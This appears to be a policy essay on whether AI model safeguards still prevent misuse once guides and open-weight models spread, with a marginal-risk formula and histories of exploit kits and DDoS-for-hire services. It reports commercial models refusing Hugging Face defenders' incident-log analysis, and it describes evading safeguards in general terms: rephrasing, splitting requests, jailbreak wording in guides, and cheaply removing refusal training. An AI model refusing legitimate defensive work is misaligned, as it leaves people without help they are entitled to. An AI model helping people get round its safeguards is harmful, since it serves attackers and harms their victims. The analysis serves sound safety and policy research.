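# Do AI Model Safeguards Still Matter Once How-To Guides Spread?

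## The question, and how to measure what a safeguard prevents

Safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI) models are the measures developers use to limit misuse of their models. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, filter what users type and what models produce, monitor accounts for abuse, and sometimes restrict who gets access. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though developers protect image generators in much the same way. Critics object that tutorials, ready-made tools and other models that anyone can download already provide most of what a safeguarded model declines to supply.

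The objection is partly right, but how right it is varies a good deal by type of harm. Judging a given case requires some knowledge of what the alternatives supply and how many people try.

### The case against refusals

The strongest sceptical argument is that a refusal, meaning a model's declining to help with a request, only withholds text. If the same text is in a tutorial, someone who can follow a tutorial loses only a few minutes. Someone who can't would probably not get far with a chatbot's instructions either, since somebody still has to carry them out. On this view, refusals stop only people who were never going to succeed. A tutorial also has to be written only once and can then be copied freely, whereas a safeguard has to work on every request. Sceptics also object that refusals affect honest users.

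Sceptics have a good example in an incident from July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, found that an attacker running an autonomous AI agent had got into some of its internal data. SiliconANGLE reported in *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) that when staff asked leading commercial models for help with the logs, the models blocked the requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face carried on with GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An attacker could presumably have made the same switch. AsiaOne, in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), reported fears that restrictions like those on the commercial models would push cybersecurity customers towards Chinese developers.

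The argument is weakest in its step about people who can't follow a tutorial. A tutorial is fixed, so it can't help further when a step fails on the reader's own machine, while a model can look at the error and suggest a repair. There may be many people who would fail with the tutorial but succeed with the model, or hardly any, and finding out requires empirical evidence.

### What developers can do, and to which models

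Developers produce refusals mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, including refusals. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, that this usually makes the model refuse some harmless requests too. Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it. Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over a longer period. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a hypothetical developer might combine these safeguards. In their example, filters block and log bad requests. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under another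 name. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse) and patches the holes every 24 hours.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, so developers layer several safeguards. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cited tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time.

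Almost all of these measures depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider sees the requests and can change or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download, run and alter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the effects of release as wider access, easier customisation, use on private hardware, weaker monitoring, and no way to take the model back. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use any filters. Refusals trained into the model by fine-tuning are only slightly harder to remove, and Clifford cites a study that undid them on several of Meta's early Llama models for under $200. Most of what an open-weight developer can still do happens before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk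 Management* (2026) sorts the options by phase, from curating the training data, through testing how well the model resists tampering, to releasing it in stages and tracing the models derived from it.

### Three kinds of guide

Here, "guide" means anything that packages a harmful technique for others to use, such as a manual, a video course or a rented tool with a help page. A safeguard's possible effect on a guide depends on whether the guide relies on a model and, if so, whose model it is.

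Many how-to guides don't involve an AI model. They may be older than chatbots, and a model provider can do nothing about them. A provider's refusals matter to readers of such a guide only if a model would have given them help that the guide doesn't.

Other guides include a step that requires readers to send a specific request to a specific hosted chatbot, often with wording meant to get past its refusal. These guides are fragile because the provider can log every reader's request and find the pattern if thousands of people copy the same wording. The provider can then retrain the model, adjust a filter, ban the accounts or tighten identity checks, and the step stops working for every reader, including people who download the guide later.

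A guide built on an open-weight model has no such dependency. The reader keeps the model files, which still work even if the developer later publishes a safer version. Kapoor and colleagues mention two partial exceptions, though neither affects a copy on a private machine: distribution sites can stop further downloads, and companies that run open models for paying customers know which models those customers use and could watch for abuse.

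So a provider can break only the guides that include a step run on its own computers. Even then, the reader may use another model for that step, so how much breaking the guide prevents depends on how good the substitute is.

### Counting what a safeguard prevents

Take a group of *n* people who would attempt some harm if an unrestricted model were available. Let *U* be the chance that one of them succeeds with that unrestricted model and whatever guides and tools exist. Let *S* be the chance that the same person succeeds with the safeguarded model and every alternative: guides, tools, hired help, other models, jailbreaks. Then

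harm prevented = *n* × (*U* − *S*)

The result is a number of successes. Multiplying it by the average damage per success gives the total damage in money or injuries. People who give up because the safeguard is too much trouble stay in *n* and count as failures in *S*, so the sum includes deterrence.

The baseline, *B*, is the chance of success without access to the model. The unrestricted model's marginal uplift, *U* − *B*, is how much it raises a person's chance of success. A safeguard can't prevent more than that, because a person can always ignore the safeguarded model and still have the baseline chance. It prevents less if it lets some help through.

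A safeguard's effect needs to be measured separately for different groups of people. A professional criminal may succeed equally often with or without the model, and a bored teenager may fail either way. Any harm a safeguard prevents is harm that people between these extremes would have caused, and an average over everyone can hide this effect.

The difference can reach zero in two ways. The first is that the alternatives catch up with the model, so that *S* rises to equal *U*, for example because an open-weight model now does the job as well as the hosted one. For many tasks this may only be a matter of time, since the 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The second is that the model adds nothing to the guide. If a rented tool does all the work, its user gains nothing from even an unrestricted chatbot, so a refusal prevents nothing. Showing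 that alternatives have caught up requires comparing models, while showing that the model adds nothing requires comparing people who have the guide alone with people who also have an unrestricted model.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before a guide appears, 10,000 people attempt a fraud. With an unrestricted model, 1.0% of them would succeed, while 0.1% do with the safeguarded model and the alternatives. The safeguard therefore prevents 90 successful frauds (100 minus 10). Then somebody publishes a good guide, which raises the success rates to 1.2% and 0.6%, respectively. Because the fraud now looks easy, 30,000 people try it, and the safeguard prevents 180 successes (360 minus 180). The total prevented has doubled, even though each person's gain from an unrestricted model has shrunk by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6 percentage points.

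| Invented case | People who try | *U* | *S* | Successes without safeguard | Successes with safeguard | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guide | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Guide, and the crowd triples | 30,000 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| Guide, and the crowd barely grows | 12,000 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 144 | 72 | 72 |
| Guide, and alternatives nearly match the model | 30,000 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 360 | 330 | 30 |
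| Alternatives catch up completely | 30,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| Guide so complete that no model helps | 30,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 600 | 600 | 0 |

With these percentages, the guide makes the safeguard more valuable only if the crowd grows past 15,000. Below that, the sceptic is right that the guide makes the safeguard less valuable, though preventing 72 frauds still matters. The sceptic is also right that many more frauds can succeed despite the safeguard. In the tripled-crowd case, the safeguard prevented more frauds than before, but successes with it in place still rose from 10 to 180.

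The safeguard used to stop 90% of successes and now stops 50%, but these proportions are a poor guide to what it is worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why changes in risk should be stated in absolute terms: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The number of people who try, *n*, is hard to estimate because guides may bring in new people or mostly serve people who would have tried anyway. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, at least show that this number belongs in the calculation. They split the risk in nine cyberattack scenarios into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage done, and found that none of the four was the key factor in the harm AI adds. When they asked nine security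 experts for estimates in one scenario, the answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the chances of success. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Confident claims about how many people a guide has recruited call for the same caution.

### Marginal risk, and the choice of baseline

The habit of asking "compared with what?" owes a lot to Kapoor and colleagues. In early 2024, the debate over open-weight models had stalled. One side pointed out that a model could produce dangerous information, and the other that the information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment of marginal risk, the additional risk to society beyond that from existing technology or closed models. An analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models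 and the defences that exist without them. The analyst next presents evidence that open models add risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier misuse studies and found the analysis incomplete in six.

They also applied it to two cases and reached very different answers. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models successfully. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models let unskilled people make images that had once required skill, and plausible defences looked hard to put in place. The general lesson, that the answer depends on the misuse,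 has held up better than the verdict on software flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, have since found that a freely downloadable model can build complete cyber exploits on its own.

The framework's stated limits are that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A more serious problem is that the answer depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparison with a world without modern AI from comparison with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. Under the second comparison, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps rising. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*,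 call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

*S* in the formula includes every alternative available at the time, including other AI models, so it has the same problem. Suppose two hosted models are equally capable and both have safeguards, which together prevent 90 frauds (another invented number). One provider drops its safeguards and all 90 happen. The other provider can then truthfully say that dropping its own safeguards would make no difference, because they no longer prevent any frauds. The number prevented can therefore be zero for one provider's safeguards even when it is large for the two providers' safeguards together.

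The essay *Marginal risk is BS* raises a moral objection here. It compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second careless laboratory would not excuse the first. That seems right about what a developer may do, but it doesn't change the calculation of what a safeguard prevents. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* raises a practical concern. It points out that a company can rarely be sure a competitor's protections are weaker, so it may lower its own on a mistaken belief and increase the total risk.

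### Is safety a property of the model?

Another objection to safeguards doesn't depend on guides. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually can't determine whether it is helping with something harmful, because that depends on context it isn't given. Their best example is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to open a malicious link or file. A phishing email is an ordinary email about something like an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the linked page or attachment, which the attacker has no reason to show the model, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

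They make the same argument about disinformation, since an attacker can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards, and about biological weapons, since most of a would-be attacker's questions would be general ones about biology. They conclude that defences belong mainly downstream, where attackers use the outputs. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious links work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

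The argument is that *S* stays close to *U* however well the refusals work, because the safeguarded model still supplies the innocent-looking pieces. This is hard to rebut for phishing. It is weaker for biology, because the argument there adds a second claim, that the information is readily available online, and then says the real difficulty is laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might help with that work, and if it does, a safeguard can withhold some uplift.

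Narayanan and Kapoor are also more moderate than their title. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context and that models should refuse to make them, and they say that training models to refuse has some use. They think monitoring is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, sometimes alongside the attack itself, and the prospect of a ban or prosecution may deter people. Monitoring is also a safeguard, which hosted models have and downloaded ones mostly lack, so their essay is a case against relying on refusals much more than against safeguards in general. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections make sense in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Given the exceptions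 they make, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that.

### Friction

The remaining reply to the sceptic is that safeguards can still matter even though a determined person can get round them. They make misuse riskier and require more time, money and skill, so some people give up while others persist.

Clymer and colleagues calculate the harm a safeguard prevents by estimating yearly harm for the unrestricted model and subtracting the estimate for the safeguarded one. Each estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the damage per success and the average chance of success. The chance of success rises with the time a person puts in, and people differ in how much time they will spend. With safeguards, a person who needs a certain number of answers from the model must spend the original working time plus the time it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer measures this added time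 by paying testers to try to evade them.

A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows whom safeguards stop. Suppose a project takes 40 days with an unrestricted model, and safeguards add 30 days of searching for jailbreaks. The safeguards stop people who would quit between day 40 and day 70. Everyone else fails or succeeds regardless. If a guide that needs no AI gets the job done in 50 days, anyone with 50 days to spend will use it, and the safeguards stop only those who would quit between day 40 and day 50. Safeguards can't delay people more than switching to the next best route would, so a guide can remove most of the safeguards' effect without removing all of it.

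Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes a fixed number of attempts, which a popular guide might change. Still, it illustrates an advantage of hosted models, which is that their providers can fix a jailbreak after it appears. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard appeared overnight, but the risk took three months to cross the danger threshold because the attempts in question take people weeks or months. A provider that fixed the jailbreak within one month would have been in time. Clymer and colleagues concede that this reasoning is much harder to sustain where a handful of requests is enough to do serious harm, since a safeguard then has little work to slow down. Posts on cybercrime forums since 2022 are one source of evidence on whether real offenders give up when faced with such delays.

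## Exploit kits and the market for ready-made cybercrime, 2006 to 2020

Criminals could rent ready-made attacks years before they could ask a chatbot for help. The best-documented product was the exploit kit, rented software that automatically attacks known flaws in the browsers of people who visit a web page. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.) Customers didn't have to write any code or understand the flaws. That makes the kit a commodity technique, meaning one packaged so that people can use it without understanding it. The history of this trade shows how much packaging helped people who lacked the skill, and where they still got stuck. It can't show directly what a safeguard prevents, because AI models played no part in the trade.

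### From WebAttacker to Fallout

Histories of exploit kits usually begin with WebAttacker, a Russian kit from 2006. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) traces kits back at least as far as MPack, from the same year. Early sellers mostly charged a one-off fee, and buyers ran the software themselves. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, made renting popular, an arrangement that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, called "cyberattacking for the masses". Blackhole's author gave each customer a server with the kit already installed, registered the web addresses and kept the exploits up to date. The customer found the victims and chose which malicious program to install on their computers.

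Blackhole led the market, but the size of its lead is uncertain. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats a claim that it accounted for 95% of the malicious web addresses researchers found in the second half of 2011. Grier and colleagues put its share at 29% in spring 2012. Their figure is safer to use because they describe the data behind it, about 77,000 malicious addresses that came mostly from Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people away from dangerous sites.

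Police arrested Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, in 2013, and the kit disappeared. Angler, RIG and other kits replaced it. In 2016 Russian police arrested 50 people whom investigators linked to Angler, and over the next few years the open trade shrank. Recorded Future's *Exploit Kits, Though in Decline, Remain Powerful Tool for Delivering Malware* (2020) counts ten new kits in 2017, five in 2018 and four in 2019. In 2020 the seller of Fallout, one of the newer kits, stopped answering would-be customers on the forum where he advertised, and RIG's seller announced an indefinite break.

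Some of the trade had moved out of public view. In January 2013, Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* reported that Blackhole's author was buying exploits for a second, more expensive kit that he shared with far fewer people. By 2020, according to Recorded Future, sellers no longer advertised most of the kits still in use. In The Record's *Exploit Kits, Once a Favorite of Cybercriminals, Move To Private Marketplaces*, an analyst explained that sellers avoid advertising because researchers are more likely to find an openly sold kit and get the flaws it uses fixed. Counts of public kits and forum posts therefore probably exaggerate the decline. The Record belongs to Recorded Future, so its article does not independently confirm the company's report.

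### Who did what, and for how much

Grier and colleagues describe an attack split among people who might never meet. The kit author maintained the exploits. Traffic sellers supplied visitors, often by redirecting them from hacked legitimate websites. The customer brought a malicious program and a plan for making money from the infected computers, such as stealing passwords or selling fake antivirus software.

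Rents were low enough for an amateur. These are sellers' asking prices, as Grier and colleagues and Recorded Future give them:

| Kit | Shortest rental | One month |
|---|---|---|
| Blackhole, 2012 | $50 (an hour) | $500 |
| RIG 3.0, about 2015 to 2017 | $50 (a day) | $700 |
| Fallout, 2018 | $50 (a day) | $900 |
| Fallout, by 2020 | $400 (a week) | $1,300 |
| RIG 4.0, end of 2019 | $100 (a day) | $1,200 |

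Grier and colleagues were puzzled that an hour of Blackhole cost a tenth as much as a month. The longer price trend is also unclear. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, found that kit prices fell between 2010 and 2017 on a Russian forum that took him about six months to get into. But Palo Alto Networks, writing while the trade was still growing, said that average prices had doubled in two years. Allodi's sample contained only six kits, so a few expensive or cheap ones could easily account for the difference.

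Visitors were even cheaper. One service paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visitors, whom it sent on to Blackhole. Grier and colleagues report that Blackhole infected 9% to 14% of the computers that reached it. A thousand visitors would then yield 90 to 140 infected computers, and the traffic would cost roughly one to three cents for each. The real cost was higher, since this leaves out the kit's rent and the middleman's profit. The infection rate is also weak evidence, because it comes from screenshots of the kit's own control panel, and cheap traffic may have had a lower rate. RIG's seller claimed a similar 10% to 15% in 2019, but this was in advertising, where he had a reason to exaggerate.

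Some services went further and sold finished infections. The customer supplied a program, and the service found the visitors, ran the exploits and installed the program. By 2012, someone with no technical skill could pay to have a program of their choice installed on strangers' computers. Grier and colleagues found 32 families of malicious software spreading through web pages in this way, and linked Blackhole to more of them than any other kit.

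Defenders were already making the business harder, and web addresses that hosted exploits stayed in use for a median of only 2.5 hours. But sellers replaced them just as quickly, and Google's list was often too slow. It directly included only 22% of the addresses, mostly longer-lived ones, and a typical listed address had received visitors for 17 hours before Google flagged it. Grier and colleagues concluded that sites hosting exploits were under immense pressure, but not enough to stop the trade.

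### What a beginner could buy, and what was missing

Infecting computers is only one step in making money from them. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, examined how many of the other steps were for sale on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. These hidden sites were best known for selling drugs, and their buyers and sellers concealed their identities. The researchers reasoned that commodities are interchangeable, so people can buy them from a stranger in a single transaction. Anonymous markets were therefore a natural place to sell any parts of cybercrime that had become commodities.

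The researchers broke eight criminal business models, including ransomware, card fraud and spam, into 13 components that a criminal might want to buy. They labelled 1,500 listings by hand and trained a classifier to sort about 44,000 into ten of those components, plus retail goods such as fake documents and stolen streaming accounts. Sales figures weren't available, so they counted each piece of customer feedback as one sale at the price listed at the time.

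| What was for sale | Listings | Revenue, 2011 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cashing out (mostly stolen card details) | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 |
| E-mail lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 |
| Phone services | 261 | $74,587 |
| Malicious software | 310 | $57,598 |
| Networks of infected computers | 125 | $46,904 |
| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 |
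| Remote-access tools | 105 | $16,070 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $12,815 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |
| Guides and tutorials (retail) | 5,049 | $2,620,635 |

The ten components together brought in about $8.5 million, and cashing out accounted for 93% of it. The other nine made about $610,000 in six years. Guides, which the researchers counted as retail goods, earned more than four times as much as those nine combined. That is a striking result, but sales figures don't show whether buyers succeeded. Van Wegberg and colleagues also warn that "selling a guide is not the same as outsourcing a cybercrime component", since the buyer still has to do the work.

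Even keyword searches found no listings for three of the 13 components: malicious JavaScript, which runs in a visitor's browser; web injects, which alter what a victim sees on a bank's website; and customer support. In a ransomware scheme, customer support means guiding frightened and inexperienced victims through the payment. Other components were available only in part. Phone lines were for sale, for instance, but apparently nobody offered to make the calls that talk victims into a scam.

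Van Wegberg and colleagues infer that some steps remained hard to buy. Ransomware reportedly earned over $1 billion in 2016, and several of its parts were on sale. The researchers argue that if newcomers could have bought every part of the business, many would have entered and sales of the parts would have soared. Sales grew only modestly.

This inference fails if the missing trade was taking place elsewhere, as it clearly was for exploit kits. Fallout's seller accepted up to 25 customers at a time. At the full price of $1,300 a month, which he often discounted, 25 customers would have paid him $32,500 in one month, nearly twice what the eight markets took for exploits in six years. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that these markets are poorly suited to subscriptions. Web injects must have been on sale somewhere too, since Recorded Future covered them alongside kits in its series on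 criminal commodities. The revenue figures are also minimums. The researchers estimated AlphaBay's total sales, including drugs, at $223 million, while American prosecutors counted about $450 million in deposits, a figure the researchers consider somewhat too high.

So the study shows that a stranger with money couldn't get everything from the most accessible shops, but not that a component was unavailable everywhere. The most telling gap is customer support, because it takes continuing work with particular victims and is hard to sell in a single anonymous purchase. Even for what was on sale, buyers needed to find a reliable seller. A follow-up paper, *Go See a Specialist?* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020), found that the seller's profile was a better predictor of a product's sales than the product's features were.

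### Why attackers kept using old exploits

Rented exploit kits relied on a few old software flaws. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that kits contained at most ten exploits, and in later years only three or four, yet drove millions of attacks. On the forum Allodi studied, the typical flaw had been public for 294 days when a kit first included an exploit for it.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this as a matter of cost. An exploit is expensive to develop and cheap to reuse, so someone attacking the public at large should keep the old one until it stops paying. Suppose an exploit works on a share *θ* of *N* computers, and owners fix the flaw at a rate *λ*. After time *t*, the number still exposed is

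*N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*)

The attacker should put off developing a new exploit as long as

*C* / (*rN*) > *δ* / (*λ* + *δ*) × (*θ*new − *θ*old)

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *rN* is the most the attacker could expect to earn from all the computers, and *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The last bracket is the additional share of computers that the new exploit would let the attacker reach. As an invented example, if *rN* is $1 million, *λ* and *δ* are equal, and the new exploit raises the attacker's reach from 30% to 31%, the exploit is worth developing only if it costs less than $5,000. A second exploit for the same version of the same program adds no computers, so it isn't worth developing at any price.

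They tested the model on about two million attack records from computers running Symantec's security software. On each computer, they compared an attack with a later one, which usually targeted the same flaw. Even when the two were 1,000 days apart, the exploit was the same in about 20% of cases. The main exception, two exploits used against one version of Internet Explorer, fits the theory because the second was almost a copy of the first and would have taken almost no work to write. An AI model that makes exploits easier to write would also lower *C* and could shorten these delays.

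*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) had earlier found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it. It also used Symantec's records, so it isn't independent confirmation. Allodi's forum evidence is independent, and it is consistent with the same pattern. The cause is less certain than the pattern. The 2021 study acknowledges that too few people may have been able to write exploits, or that attackers may have struggled to find reliable suppliers. Its regressions explain only about 13% of the variation in how many computers were attacked.

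Price also seems to have influenced which exploits criminals used. Allodi checked 78 exploits from the forum he studied against Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. In his fullest model, doubling a package's price was associated with roughly half the odds that its exploit appeared in those records. This is a correlation, and its size is doubtful because only 12 of the 78 exploits never appeared. Still, we would expect this result if friction discourages real criminals as well as hypothetical ones.

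### What ended the open trade

Recorded Future offers several explanations for the decline, including arrests, safer browsers and a change in what criminals wanted, but says the true reason the main recent kits became less active is unknown. The evidence for these causes is uneven.

Arrests clearly removed individual kits. Blackhole didn't survive its author's arrest, but other kits took its customers. The forum Allodi studied began vetting new members after Russian police arrested a prominent member the same year, but it later relaxed its checks. The evidence that the Angler arrests had an effect is even weaker. Recorded Future links them to a fall in mentions of Angler and RIG on criminal forums, but the arrests came in 2016, the fall began in late 2017, and mentions don't measure attacks. The effect of police action on denial-of-service attacks for hire has been measured better.

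The evidence for safer browsers is stronger, mainly because of what happened to Java, a browser add-on that kits once attacked heavily. In 2013 the major browsers began blocking add-ons by default, and an update tightened Java's own security settings. Allodi found that the number of new Java exploits on the forum he studied then fell sharply. Blackhole's author was also arrested that year, but an arrest should have hurt sales of every kind of exploit, and new exploits for Microsoft and Adobe products kept arriving at a steady rate. The comparison is a good one, though it rests on only 15 Java exploits in seven years.

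Automatic updates should have had a similar effect across all software, and the formula for exposed computers gives a rough idea of how large it could be. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which fixes took more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable computers. If automatic updates cut six months to an assumed two weeks, the total time computers were exposed to each exploit would fall to about a thirteenth. A kit that had been profitable might no longer earn enough to cover its rent. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the decline automatic updates caused. The direct evidence is that the surviving kits depended on software that users had not updated. Recorded Future describes a September 2020 campaign in which the Fallout kit used one flaw in Internet Explorer and one in Flash, both of which the makers had already fixed.

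Flash, Adobe's add-on for video and games, was the kits' main target for years. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) reported that it was on more than a billion connected systems. The open trade in kits had shrunk before Adobe stopped supporting Flash on December 31, 2020, so the end of support can't explain the decline. Flash's gradual disappearance from browsers before then may have contributed. Flash flaws dominated Recorded Future's lists of the most exploited flaws in 2015 and 2016, but only one made the list for 2018. Yet the most exploited flaw of 2019 was in Flash, and at least ten kits used it.

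Demand also changed, as ransomware gangs increasingly chose large organisations as victims and could buy access to networks that someone else had already broken into. Recorded Future considers this the most likely overall reason for the decline of public kits. It fits the browser explanation, since buying access becomes more attractive as kits become less effective. The Record mentions a group that switched in late 2020 from exploit kits to tricking visitors to a pornography site. The group switched because better software had made the visitors' computers harder to attack.

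Safer software seems to me the best supported of these explanations, and it accounts for the decline in mass infections better than arrests do.

The same evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for placing defences where attacks land, at least when the target is software that its maker can fix for all users at once.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Exploit kit sellers wanted criminal customers, whereas AI model providers can refuse them, but kit sellers also turned some applicants away. According to Recorded Future, they usually accepted no more than 25 to 30 customers and checked each applicant's reputation and technical skill. Fallout's seller cancelled the subscriptions of customers who attacked computers in blacklisted countries, usually those of the former Soviet Union. These rules protected the sellers, above all from the police, but did not protect victims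 in other countries. They also made kits less accessible to beginners, who might be able to afford the rent but fail the background check.

An AI provider can refuse requests to protect victims, but most people who ask a model about software flaws may have good reasons, and a refusal does them some harm. Kit sellers didn't have this problem. Practically everyone who rented a kit meant to commit a crime, so cutting off customers harmed nobody honest.

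Rented kits resembled hosted models in that they ran on computers the supplier controlled. The supplier could cut off a customer, and the supplier's arrest could end the service for everyone. An open-weight model is closer to the early kits that buyers ran themselves, though it should keep its value longer. A kit becomes less useful as people fix the flaws it attacks, and its owner then needs new exploits from the author. A downloaded model can still write persuasive messages years later, and software updates don't make people immune to them.

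The kit trade also suggests that a model's refusals would have mattered more for the steps of a crime that were hard to buy. If a capable chatbot had existed in 2012, its refusal to write a browser exploit would have prevented little crime by beginners, who could rent a working set for $50. They would have gained more from help with talking a victim through a ransom payment or into a phone scam. Both take patient conversation, which language models do well and at low cost.

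## Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A booter is a website that, for a few dollars, floods a target of the customer's choice with traffic until the target's website or internet connection stops working. This is a denial-of-service attack, or DDoS (distributed denial of service) when the traffic comes from many machines at once. People who rented exploit kits still had to find victims and a way to make money from them, but booter customers have little to do beyond choosing a target and paying. Because they need no technical skill, booters are a good test of whether other kinds of friction still matter once a technique has become a commodity.

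*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) gives $10 to $20 as a typical price for a month of attacks. Most attacks last a few minutes and can disable a home connection or an unprotected website, though seldom a well-defended one. Customers mainly use them to knock opponents out of online games, and some teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams. Sellers often call their sites "stressers" and claim they are for testing one's own servers. Many customers wrongly believe that buying an attack is legal.

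### How researchers counted the attacks

Booters often bounce their traffic off badly configured machines elsewhere on the internet. Since 2014, Cambridge researchers have run decoys that imitate these machines and record each attack's target without passing the traffic on. The decoys miss other types of attack, and they caught only about a third of the attacks in one large booter's log. Collier and colleagues therefore also used the running totals of attacks that booters publish to impress customers. Sellers have a motive to inflate these totals, but the figures passed statistical checks for fakery and fell sharply when the decoy counts did.

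Attack numbers were rising by about 1% a week and varied with the school holidays, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Collier and colleagues instead fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary widely, to weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + interventions

An intervention with coefficient *β* multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^*β*. The coefficient for a takedown in December 2018 was −0.393, or about 32% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season.

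The researchers looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, added an intervention term for each one, and then matched it to an event in the news. All five significant dips had a match, which is encouraging. But picking periods because their counts were low makes the effects look larger and more certain than they would if the researchers had fixed the dates in advance.

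### What the forum closure and the takedowns achieved

The last column of this table multiplies the fall in attacks by its duration to give a rough idea of how many weeks' worth of attacks did not take place.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
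| Webstresser takedown, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI takedown, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

HackForums, a large English-language forum, had a section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner closed the section after a phone call from an FBI agent. The closure didn't shut down any booters, yet attacks fell by 30% worldwide and by 48% in the UK. The closure may not explain the whole drop, because Israeli police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, a major booter, seven weeks earlier.

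Webstresser was the biggest booter (a site selling denial-of-service attacks) when police arrested its alleged administrators in four countries. Attacks dipped briefly, starting a fortnight later, but those on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation. In a wider operation in December 2018, the FBI seized 15 web domains and arrested three operators. Two of the three leading booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

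The largest drop in attacks followed the sentencing of a man behind Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Collier and colleagues don't attribute the drop to the sentence, because other events were disrupting the market at the time and court cases had no consistent effect. They are probably right, but if attacks can fall by 40% for unclear reasons, then the timing of the drops in the other rows is also weak evidence that the interventions caused them. Arrests alone did little. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, a follow-up by Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), found no significant change after three campaigns that produced 38 arrests.

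APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) gave a less favorable assessment of the December 2018 takedown. It reported that one seized booter had a new domain among the world's million most popular sites within three days. It concluded that seizing the websites did not help victims, since the machines that booters bounce traffic off probably stayed online. Collier and colleagues reply that the study did find a reduction, and may have underestimated it because it used only about four months of data and did not account for seasonal variation.

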